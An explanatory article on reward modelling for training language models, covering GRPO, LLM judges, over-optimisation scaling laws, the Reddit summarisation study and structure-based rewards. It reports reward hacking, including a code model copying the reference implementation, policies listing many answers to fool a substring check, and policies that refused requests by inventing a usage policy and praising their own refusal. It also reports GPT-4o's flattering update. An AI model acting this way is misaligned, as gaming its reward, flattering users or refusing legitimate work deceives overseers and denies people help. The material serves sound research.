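# Reward modelling when feedback is subjective or unavailable

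## Tasks with no answer key

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and adjusting it slightly so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers apply it to language models late in training, after a model has learned to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. By then the model can produce many different answers to one question, some good and some poor, and reinforcement learning makes the good ones more common. Scoring is difficult when the answer is a short story or a plan for an experiment, because a program cannot mark these the way it can mark a sum. Reward modelling is the work of building something to score such answers in place of a reader.

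Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every answer it could give, and they call the score an answer receives the reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarises the procedure as a short cycle: sample several answers to several questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat with the same questions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a run of 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That comes to about 5.3 million scored answers, more than any group of experts could have read.

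### How a score becomes an update

A reward of 6 means little until one knows what the other answers to the same question received. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind that run and behind much of the later research on rewards, therefore scores each answer against its neighbours. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in an earlier paper on mathematics. For every answer in a group, GRPO computes an advantage:

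A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that prompt. Take four answers, A to D, scored 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, so the differences from it are −3, −1, +1 and +3. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average 5, and the square root of 5 is about 2.24. Dividing each difference by 2.24 gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. (Some software divides the sum of squares by 3 instead of 4, a choice of convention that *OR Else* (2026) lists among the things that affect the estimate. The advantages then shrink to ±1.16 and ±0.39, with the same signs.)

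The update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, more strongly the further the advantage is from zero. To keep the steps small, the algorithm removes any further gain from changing an answer's probability beyond a set ratio, and it applies a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from an earlier copy of itself.

| Answer | Score | Advantage | Score plus 10 | Advantage | Score with B and C swapped | Advantage |
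|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.34 | 12 | −1.34 | 2 | −1.34 |
| B | 4 | −0.45 | 14 | −0.45 | 6 | +0.45 |
| C | 6 | +0.45 | 16 | +0.45 | 4 | −0.45 |
| D | 8 | +1.34 | 18 | +1.34 | 8 | +1.34 |

Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because the mean rises by 10 as well and the subtraction removes it. Doubling every score changes nothing either, since the standard deviation doubles too; *MO-GRPO* (2025) sets out the algebra. A grader who is uniformly harsh or uniformly generous does no harm, then. (The cancellation holds for the reward as a whole. If a reward adds a mark for style to a mark for accuracy, stretching one of the two can reverse the order of two answers.)

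When the grader misranks B and C by swapping their scores, training makes the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often a grader's random errors reverse the direction of training in this way. By its formula, errors with a standard deviation of two points would cause training to push B or C in the wrong direction about 28% of the time, compared with about 4% for A or D. Answers with scores near the group average are the most likely to be affected, and most answers in a group fall in that range.

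Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate tiny differences. *ViRA* (2026) gives the example of a group of 12 correct answers, one of which has a tiny extra penalty. That answer receives an advantage of −3.32 however tiny the penalty is, while a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct receives only −1. If 12 stories are about equally good and a grader marks one of them a tenth of a point lower for no reason, training treats that as a large difference.

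### When a program can do the marking

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against a known solution, a set of tests or a rule. In one of Lambert's simple examples, a model asked for the sum of all primes below 20 earns 1 if its final number is 77 and 0 otherwise. In another, a model asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers earns 1 if the code returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10. The team that named the method, which included Lambert, first considered calling it learning from "ground truth" rewards. They chose "verifiable" because a test can accept many correct programs, while "ground truth" suggests there is only one.

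DeepSeek's run used two rewards, one for a correct final result and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The model was given no human-written reasoning to imitate in this phase. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Several things favoured mathematics and code. Checks take little enough compute to run in very large numbers. *X-Coder* (2026), which builds synthetic programming problems for training, reports running code about 24 million times to verify 200,000 samples. The starting model also has to succeed some of the time, because a group of 16 wrong answers gets 16 equal rewards and so has no advantages to learn from. By 2024 the leading models were good enough. Most important for what follows, the check stays valid as the policy changes. The sum of those primes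 is 77 at every training step. DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them in long runs, and they name writing as a task where a dependable reward is hard to construct.

### Four situations

Another of Lambert's prompts asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics. Unlike an answer about prime numbers, the explanation has to be judged on its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, call such tasks "fuzzy", meaning that nobody can verify their results easily and objectively. The term is useful but too broad. Fuzzy tasks are hard to score for different reasons, so four situations need to be distinguished.

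1. A program can check the answer. The sum of the primes and the Fibonacci function belong here.
2. Experts can judge the answer, but only a few times. Ye and Benton's example is a 1,000-word plan for the first experiment in a project on AI alignment. A competent researcher can tell a sound plan from a weak one, but few people qualify and careful reading takes time.
3. Competent judges legitimately disagree. Two experienced editors may rank the same two short stories in opposite orders without either having made a mistake.
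4. Nobody can judge the answer reliably. A proposed scientific hypothesis may be important or worthless, and the standards for deciding may become clear only after long experimentation, a difficulty that Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, raise about automated discovery.

Each problem needs a different remedy. When expert time is scarce, each judgement is useful, and the aim is to get more out of it. When judges disagree, more judgements will measure the spread of taste more precisely but won't narrow it, so somebody has to decide whose taste the reward should represent, or how to average several. When nobody can judge, more labels may repeat a shared error. Research on debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge, addresses this last problem.

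Judgement on a task can be scarce, divided or both. Medical advice, for example, can be contested and also have too few experts to assess it. Ye and Benton also train a model to write short stories, but they use one strong language model as the only expert, so there is no disagreement between judges. Their story experiment therefore tests what to do when judgement is scarce, but not when it is divided.

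### Stand-ins for a judge

When a task's answers can't be checked, developers train on a proxy reward, a number that stands in for a judgement of the answer. A common source is a reward model, which scores answers in place of a person, usually after training on human comparisons. Another is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a grade becomes a reward. Its judges read the instruction and the answer and give a whole number from 0 to 9. To get a finer signal, the researchers average the ten possible grades, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, so a judge that assigns 50% to 6 and 50% to 7 yields 6.5.

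DeepSeek combined the two methods. Its researchers had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled at random because judges tend to favour one position. They kept only the pairs with a clear difference, made sure that preferred and rejected answers had similar lengths overall, and trained a reward model for helpfulness on the resulting 66,000 pairs. Shuffling the order and balancing the lengths correct only for known faults in the judge.

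### Why automatic signals fail

The simplest substitute for a judge is a reference answer to compare against, but this fails because one answer cannot cover all the good ones. Lambert prints two short poems about a goldfish by two DeepSeek models. Both put the fish in a bowl and give it a small world to swim in, but they have hardly a line in common. If either were the answer key, the other would fail, though both do what the prompt asked. Unit tests avoid this problem by checking what a program does rather than how it is written, but a poem has no behaviour to test. The problem also arises in science and mathematics. DeepSeek's researchers found that rules could grade only some questions with known answers, so they had a language model compare responses to the rest with the reference answers.

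The next option is to measure something that usually accompanies quality. Good explanations are often longer, better organised and more assured in tone than bad ones. But these features track quality only in ordinary outputs, written by someone who was trying to do the task. Yu and colleagues collected 150 test cases, 50 each for length, formatting and tone, in which these features could mislead a judge about an answer's content. Without a written list of criteria, the nine models they tried picked the better answer between 36% and 54% of the time on average, where guessing gives about 50%. With 50 cases per feature, a score near 50% could easily be ten points off. But DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 28% on formatting, which is too low for chance and implies that the formatting was steering its choices. Because the researchers picked cases designed to mislead, the results measure susceptibility to these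 features and are a poor guide to how often the same judges err on everyday answers.

A judge's errors might be tolerable on everyday answers, but training changes the answers it scores. Any answer that the proxy overrates receives a higher advantage than it deserves, so the update makes similar answers more common in the next batch. Errors that were rare and scattered at the start therefore become frequent. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same process from the side of the reward model. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10 to the power of 5,000 possible texts of 1,000 pieces. A reward model learns from a tiny sample of these, and as training moves the policy away from that sample, the reward model's scores become extrapolations.

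Liu and colleagues used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge, trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, and then trained policies against the smaller judges. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. After this training, the two kinds agreed with the gold standard almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they behaved very differently when used to train policies. Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges earned steadily higher rewards from those judges, while the policies' gold-standard scores began to fall. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore weak evidence that it will work as a reward, because the test set contains none of the answers that policies will eventually produce when trained against that judge.

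### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation means training past the point where a rising proxy reward still means better answers. Lambert writes that optimising the proxy "causes the true objective to get better, then get worse". Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) measured this rise and fall and tied it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one when it becomes a target. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy may earn high rewards on new prompts as well, but the reward no longer tracks what people wanted.

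In reward hacking, the policy raises the proxy reward by exploiting errors in it instead of doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it similarly. The idea overlaps with overoptimization, which means training too far against a proxy reward, and researchers often use the terms interchangeably. DeepSeek's report uses the term "reward hacking" for a plot in which the helpfulness reward rises while results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, decline. The plot is good evidence that training had gone too far, and the developers limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in that stage. But it doesn't show the policy exploiting a particular error in the reward, and programming skill measures helpfulness only indirectly.

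Hacking can also appear when a program grades the answers. *Kevin* (2025) describes training a model to write fast code for graphics processors, with rewards for code that worked. A small early model often copied or called the reference implementation it was supposed to replace. It seldom wrote a correct solution of its own, so the copies were likely the only answers in their groups with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation then magnified their advantage. Copying was the easiest way to score, so the hacking didn't need a period of real improvement first.

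To detect over-optimisation, developers need a judgement that the training has not already distorted, which is hard to get. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users to an extreme degree. Before the release, benchmarks looked good and users in comparison tests preferred the new version. Expert testers had remarked that it "felt off", as Lambert recounts, but no evaluation tracked flattery.

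In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, policies trained with judges that reasoned in writing scored very highly with the gold-standard judge too, so the curves showed no over-optimisation. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the policy was refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and adding its own assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of a public benchmark, where a small Llama model with eight billion parameters won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

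## Summarising Reddit posts with a learned reward

A good summary is easier to recognise than to define, which made summarisation an early test of whether a learned reward could beat an automatic metric. OpenAI's 2020 study *Learning to summarize with human feedback* used posts from the discussion site Reddit, including one in which a 28-year-old asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. People who write long posts there often add a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. The researchers used these as reference summaries, which let them compare the standard automatic metric with a reward model trained on people's choices.

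### Counting shared words

That metric, ROUGE, measures how many words of the reference also appear in the new summary. The simplest version divides the number of shared words by the length of the reference. Suppose the reference for the gymnastics post reads "At 28, am I too old to start gymnastics?", which has nine words.

| Summary | Shared words | Shared pairs of neighbouring words |
|---|---|---|
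| At 28, I am too old to start gymnastics. | 9 of 9 | 5 of 8 |
| Is it too late for a man in his late twenties to take up the sport? | 2 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

The top summary presents a question as a verdict, yet it scores 100%. The other summary is faithful but scores 22%, because the only words it shares with the reference are "too" and "to". Stricter versions of ROUGE count pairs of neighbouring words, but the faithful summary still scores poorly on them here.

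The example slightly understates how useful ROUGE is. Its users normally average it over many documents, and a system that picks out the right content tends to share more words with the references. In the 2020 study, people preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when both summaries came from models trained only to imitate TL;DRs. For the better summaries produced by a model trained on human feedback, the figure fell to about 50%, the level of chance.

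The researchers also optimised summaries for ROUGE directly, using best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n summaries and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This needs no training, so it is an easy way to see what a reward favours. As n grew, human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE levelled off sooner, and at a much lower level, than for those selected by the reward model. The reward model had the advantage of being trained on judgements from the same kind of labeller who evaluated the results, though ROUGE also had an advantage because it compared each summary with a human-written summary of the same post.

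### From choices to scores

To train the reward model, labellers read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. These choices had to become scores. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns every item a positive strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. If each strength is e raised to the power of a score, the scores can take any value, positive or negative, and a little algebra gives:

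P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B)) = sigmoid(score A − score B)

Only the difference between the scores matters. The reward model itself is usually a language model with an extra output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word. Training adjusts it to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which is the same as making this quantity small on average:

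loss = −log P(chosen summary preferred to rejected summary)

Suppose the model gives summary A a score of 1.2 and summary B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, so the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the labeller choosing A. If the labeller did choose A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller clicked on B by mistake, a choice with a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Reversing the label in this way always raises the loss by exactly the gap between the two scores. With scores of 3.2 and 0.2, the loss is 0.05 for the right label and 3.05 for the wrong one, so a mistake about an obvious pair produces a large loss.

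Each label changes the scores in proportion to one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the first example, that is 0.27 for the right label and 0.73 for the wrong one, so one wrong label undoes nearly three right ones. If 73 labellers in 100 choose A and 27 choose B, the changes cancel and the gap between the scores stays at 1.

This is a problem for subjective tasks, because the gap between two scores reflects how much the labellers agreed, but Bradley-Terry uses it as a measure of how much better one answer is. A trivial improvement that every labeller notices will produce a bigger gap than an important one that only a few can see.

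### Eighty labellers

In an earlier project, OpenAI's labellers had often given high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered average, and the resulting models wrote average summaries. This time the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing. The researchers spent a lot of time reading summaries themselves before they wrote down what "quality" meant. They onboarded new labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room, held one-to-one video calls, and tracked how often the labellers' choices matched their own.

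The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Labellers agreed with researchers about 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The labellers had evidently learned to judge summaries much as the researchers did.

The policy then generated a million summaries and received a reward for each, with a penalty for drifting from its starting model. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way beat a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate TL;DRs. Labellers preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the posters' own 70% of the time.

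Part of that margin came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies came to write the longest ones the rules allowed. Controlling for length reduced the 70% to 65%. The human-written summaries were also fairly easy to beat, because Reddit users write their TL;DRs quickly. Labellers gave the policy's summaries a perfect overall score on a seven-point scale 45% of the time, but still found factual errors. Better evidence comes from news articles, which the policy had not been trained on. With length controlled, labellers rated its summaries above the human-written references, so the reward model had learned something more general than what makes a good Reddit post.

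### Disagreement as a ceiling

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the labeller chose. If labellers disagree, no reward model can reach 100% on this test, because it can't predict which labeller saw each pair.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) cites 73% agreement between annotators who judged answers to general instructions. The maximum accuracy of a reward model on such data can be higher than 73%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If everyone agrees on 46% of the pairs and the other 54% are toss-ups, two labellers will agree 73% of the time, and a perfect reward model will also score 73%. If every pair instead splits the labellers 84 to 16, two labellers will still agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), but a perfect reward model always picks the majority's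 choice and scores 84%. A reward model with 73% accuracy could therefore be at the maximum or 11 points below it.

OpenAI's reward model seems to have come close to the labellers' own level of agreement in at least one setting, news summaries. Its larger version matched labellers' choices about 66.5% of the time, and labellers matched each other about 66.9% of the time.

Real disagreement probably falls between the two extremes above. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) borrows a model from psychology in which people mislabel a pair more often when the two answers are close in quality. The model multiplies the quality gap by a constant representing the annotator's care, then takes the sigmoid to get the chance of a correct label. An annotator guesses when the constant is zero and almost never errs when it is very large. The model is a simulation assumption,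 not a finding from observed labelling, but it is more plausible than assuming that errors are equally likely on hard and easy pairs.

Random disagreement in the labels harms the testing of a reward model more than its training. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that reversing 30% of the labels in several datasets had little effect on the accuracy of the reward models trained on them. This follows from the loss. If everybody prefers A to B and an experimenter flips 30% of the labels, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher than B. Without the flips, the gap would keep growing during training. The flips make the model less confident, but it still ranks A above B.

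Errors that labellers share are another matter, because they all push the same way. The liking for long summaries is an example, and more labels from the same people would only have taught it more firmly. (Whether a small set of carefully checked labels can do better is a question for later experiments.)

### Where improvement stops

To test how far they could optimise against the reward model, the OpenAI researchers trained several policies with weaker and weaker penalties for drifting, and asked labellers to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, and the reward model scored the best ones above about 99% of the human-written references. Beyond that point, the predicted reward kept rising but the summaries got worse. An over-optimised summary of the gymnastics post begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with an obscene plea to change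 some "policy" that the post never mentions.

Human labels cost too much to map this curve in detail, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. This let them optimise answers for a proxy and check the gold score at every stage.

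They print the answers that one small proxy selected to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Best of n | Answer selected | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something used for stirring liquids | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
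| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten answers to choose from, the proxy scores the sponge highest, but with a hundred it scores a tornado highest. The last row shows that the gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores a pothole above a sponge. It can still stand in for a judge in an experiment on over-optimisation, even if it is not good at judging riddles. Results for single questions are also noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

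To say how hard a policy has been pushed, the researchers measured its distance from where it started. For each answer the new policy gives, take the logarithm of how much likelier that answer has become compared with the starting policy, then average over the new policy's answers. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. It is zero if nothing has changed and about 5 if typical answers have become 150 times likelier. For best-of-n sampling there is an exact expression, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000. The formulas use its square root, d:

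- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The gold score here is the average gain over the starting policy. α sets how steeply quality rises at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down, and each method has its own values. For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n (values chosen for easy arithmetic), the gain is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1.0 at d = 2, returns to 0.75 at d = 3 and falls to zero at d = 4. The first three distances correspond to choosing the best of about 6, 150 and 22,000 answers, so searching through 22,000 answers would give no better result than searching through six. The peak is at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the distance at which the gain peaks and the peak gain itself.

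The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the one for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the prediction held. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated best of the several they tried. They note that this formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

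### Why quality falls

Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the downturn. If the proxy equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true quality, only more slowly. If the noise and the quality have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score raises the true quality by half a point, however high the score. Gao and colleagues link this effect to α. They attribute the decline, and so β, mostly to answers that have moved away from those the reward model was trained on.

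As the reward model gets larger, β falls smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. α for reinforcement learning hardly changes, so using a larger reward model mainly delays the decline.

More data also helps, though Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, their reward models did barely better than chance, whatever their size. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 that guessing gives, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues add that finding the same threshold for every model size contradicts other internal OpenAI results, so it may be specific to this experiment.

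They found that using a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation, as in the summarisation study, worked much like stopping training early. The policy stopped sooner on the same curve and reached no better gold score at a given KL distance. They suspect that this depends on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also needs a much larger KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, so developers can infer little about a safe distance for one method from a safe distance for the other.

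The experiment also leaves out the ways human labels can depart from what people want, for example when labellers choose an answer that merely looks right. It measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold labels. A company training on real preferences also has no gold curve to watch.

### What later work changed

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d did about as well, so the result supports the general shape more than the logarithm. Correcting for length didn't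 fix the problem and may have made it worse.

If developers split the same distance into k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the formula implies an extra gain of β × d × log k, provided that α and β stay the same from round to round. Two rounds would add 0.69βd and four rounds 1.39βd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds in simulation, again with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three. A later refinement of this idea corrects the reward model during training with an expert's help.

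Another remedy is to train several reward models and rely less on a score the more they disagree about it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that this approach helped even when a quarter of the labels were wrong.

The missing law for data arrived in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much any policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move no further than a KL of K from its starting point. The limit grows roughly as:

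√(the smaller of log M and K)

The smaller quantity is the bottleneck. With few comparisons, moving further from the starting policy gains nothing and risks over-optimisation, so K should grow only as fast as log M.

In the paper's theoretical model, the quality of each possible answer is drawn independently from a bell curve, and a comparison gives information only about the answers in it. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the compared answers. The limit this sets on expected quality grows with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 raises the limit by about 5%, and going from 1,000 to a million raises it by about 41%.

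Real reward models do generalise to answers they haven't seen, so the theory could easily have failed in practice. To test it, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from the square root for that proxy. With larger proxies and exact labels, the tests favoured the square root.

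The curve still held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was looser. Human annotators disagree at roughly that rate, but random noise is unlike the shared preference for long summaries in 2020. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences, and with policies in actual training, to future work.

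## Rewards that use no human labels

OpenAI paid about 80 people to compare summaries, but several newer methods produce a reward without asking anyone to judge the policy's answers. Most still rely on something people wrote, such as an answer key or a web page. Structure Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL) relies on such material the least, because it scores the structure of a model's reasoning and ignores the answer.

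### Scoring the shape of the reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, compute a reward from this thinking in five steps:

1. A program splits the thinking into steps, each about a sentence long.
2. A small embedding model converts each step into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar steps.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the similar steps. Each group should correspond to one kind of work, such as planning, calculating or checking.
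4. The program draws a network with one point for each group. It links two points if a step from one group ever comes directly after a step from the other. Repeating the same move adds nothing.
5. A fixed formula scores the network:

reward = C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

L is the average number of links on the shortest route between two points. C measures local clustering. For each point with at least two neighbours, the program works out what share of the possible pairs of neighbours have a link between them, and C is the average of these shares. Each half of the formula can contribute at most 0.5. Some invented examples with four kinds of step show how it behaves:

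| Order of the steps | Links | C | L | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plan, calculate, check, conclude | 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.38 |
| plan, calculate, check, plan, check, conclude | 4 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| any order that puts every kind next to every other | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Going back to the plan once more than doubles the reward. Whether the plan was sensible or the calculation correct makes no difference.

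The formula comes from research on "small-world" networks, in which points form tight local clusters but any point is only a few links from any other. Wang, Li and colleagues expect good reasoning to have this structure, with related kinds of work close together and short paths between the rest. They cite several studies that link the structure of reasoning to its accuracy. In one, Minegishi and colleagues found that models trained to reason had a higher small-world index than their base versions, and that the index correlated with correct answers.

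This evidence supports the formula only loosely. Minegishi and colleagues built their networks from a model's internal activations, not its sentences. They also found larger diameters in the reasoning models, meaning the most distant points were further apart, whereas SARL rewards short routes. The usual small-world index compares a network with a random one, but Wang, Li and colleagues dropped it because it is unstable for such small networks. Without that comparison, the highest reward goes to a network in which every point links to every other. Their example of improved reasoning has this form, with four kinds of step, six links and a reward of 1.0. Such networks stayed rare after training, though, appearing in about one in 700 answers to a mathematics contest.

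On four mathematics benchmarks, SARL with GRPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, from 64.5% to 72.2%. Rewarding correct answers gave 71.7%, and two other label-free rewards gave 71.1% and 71.5%. Such different rewards finished within about a point of each other, in single runs, so the model probably had easy gains available that depended little on the reward. Some of these gains may have come from shorter answers. On the hardest benchmark, the untrained model's answers averaged 7,728 tokens (word pieces), close to the training limit of 8,192, and every method shortened them. If the tests had the same limit, training would have helped just by getting the model to finish its answers. On a small Llama model, SARL gained 2.0 points, compared with 4.6 for rewarding correct answers.

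Wang, Li and colleagues also tested whether selecting strongly for structure reduces accuracy. They sampled 256 answers to each of 30 contest problems from the trained model and kept the answer with the highest structure reward. Accuracy rose from 42% with a single answer to 59% with the best of 32. It then stayed near 60% up to the best of 256, while the structure reward rose from 0.71 to 0.82. They found no decline like the one Gao and colleagues measured, although that experiment went up to 60,000 answers. For 80% of the problems, at least one of the 256 answers was correct, but the answer with the highest structure reward was wrong for a quarter of these.

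### Half a point on WildBench

The open-ended results matter more here than the mathematics results. For the open-ended experiments, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 3,294 prompts about creative writing, planning, advice and similar tasks. They used SARL once with GRPO, which compares answers within a group, and once with PPO, an older algorithm that instead trains a second network to predict rewards. For comparison, they trained one model with DPO on preference labels and another with EMPO, which rewards a model for giving answers that agree with each other.

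They tested the results on *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,024 difficult requests from real chatbot users. An LLM judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 without any person reading it, using a checklist that two language models drafted and people reviewed.

| Training | WildBench score | Change with GPT-4o as judge | Change with GPT-5.6-sol | Change with Claude-5-sonnet |
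|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.91 | – | – | – |
| DPO on preference labels | 30.34 | +0.43 | −0.21 | −7.98 |
| GRPO with EMPO | 29.20 | −0.71 | −0.05 | −7.07 |
| GRPO with SARL | 39.01 | +9.10 | +5.34 | +1.82 |
| PPO with SARL | 40.26 | +10.35 | +4.93 | +4.36 |

WildBench's scale makes the gain look bigger than it is. WildBench subtracts 5 from the judge's average grade and doubles the result, and the leaderboard then multiplies by ten. A score of 29.91 is therefore a grade of about 6.5 out of 10, and 40.26 is about 7.0. The 34.6% improvement that Wang, Li and colleagues report is a rise of about half a point, or 8%, in the judge's grade.

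The main scores came from GPT-4o. With either of the newer judges, the PPO gain shrinks by more than half, to about a quarter of a point out of 10. Both SARL models still beat the untrained one under every judge, so preferences specific to GPT-4o can't explain the whole improvement. Preferences that language models share, such as some LLM judges' preference for machine-written prose, could explain more of it.

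Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between WildBench scores and the ratings that human voters gave to six leading models. But that correlation concerns the ranking of quite different models, so it is much weaker evidence that people would notice a difference of a quarter or half a point between two versions of the same small model.

The gains were also largest on the least subjective tasks. With PPO, SARL added 15.3 points on coding and 11.4 on mathematics, compared with 9.6 on planning, 6.0 on creative writing and 4.8 on information and advice. The answers got shorter, so a judge's preference for length doesn't explain these gains. On AlpacaEval, a second benchmark with an automated judge, SARL with PPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 24.0% to 30.4%. With GRPO, it reached 27.0%, slightly below EMPO's 27.6%.

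The table compares training methods as well as rewards, because DPO learns from a fixed set of answers while PPO and GRPO keep sampling new ones from the policy. It therefore doesn't show that preference labels are useless. The DPO runs may also have been poor. When the experiment was repeated with a small Llama model, DPO lowered its WildBench score from 21.9 to −19.1, which looks more like a fault in the training than a fair measure of what the labels contain.

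### Answer keys and web pages

SARL uses no information about what a good answer contains. A developer who has reference answers can instead reward agreement with them, but rules often can't recognise agreement. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that rules could check only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in their collection of exam questions, and 45.4% of the questions from a wider range of subjects. Checking the rest required a reader able to tell when differently worded answers meant the same thing.

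Su and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter model to decide whether the last step of each answer matched the reference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on 160,000 of these verdicts. The reward is the probability the small grader assigns to a match, so a doubtful match earns partial credit. On college-level questions, a policy trained this way answered 31.2% correctly, compared with 15.0% before training and 24.2% with a rule-based reward. A policy trained with the large model as the grader answered 30.3% correctly.

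In a separate experiment, the gap widened when Su and colleagues increased the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000. Accuracy with the small grader rose from 30.8% to 35.0%, while accuracy with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%. The rule gave credit whenever the reference text appeared in the answer, so a policy could exploit it by mentioning many possible answers. The accuracy figures alone don't establish that this happened.

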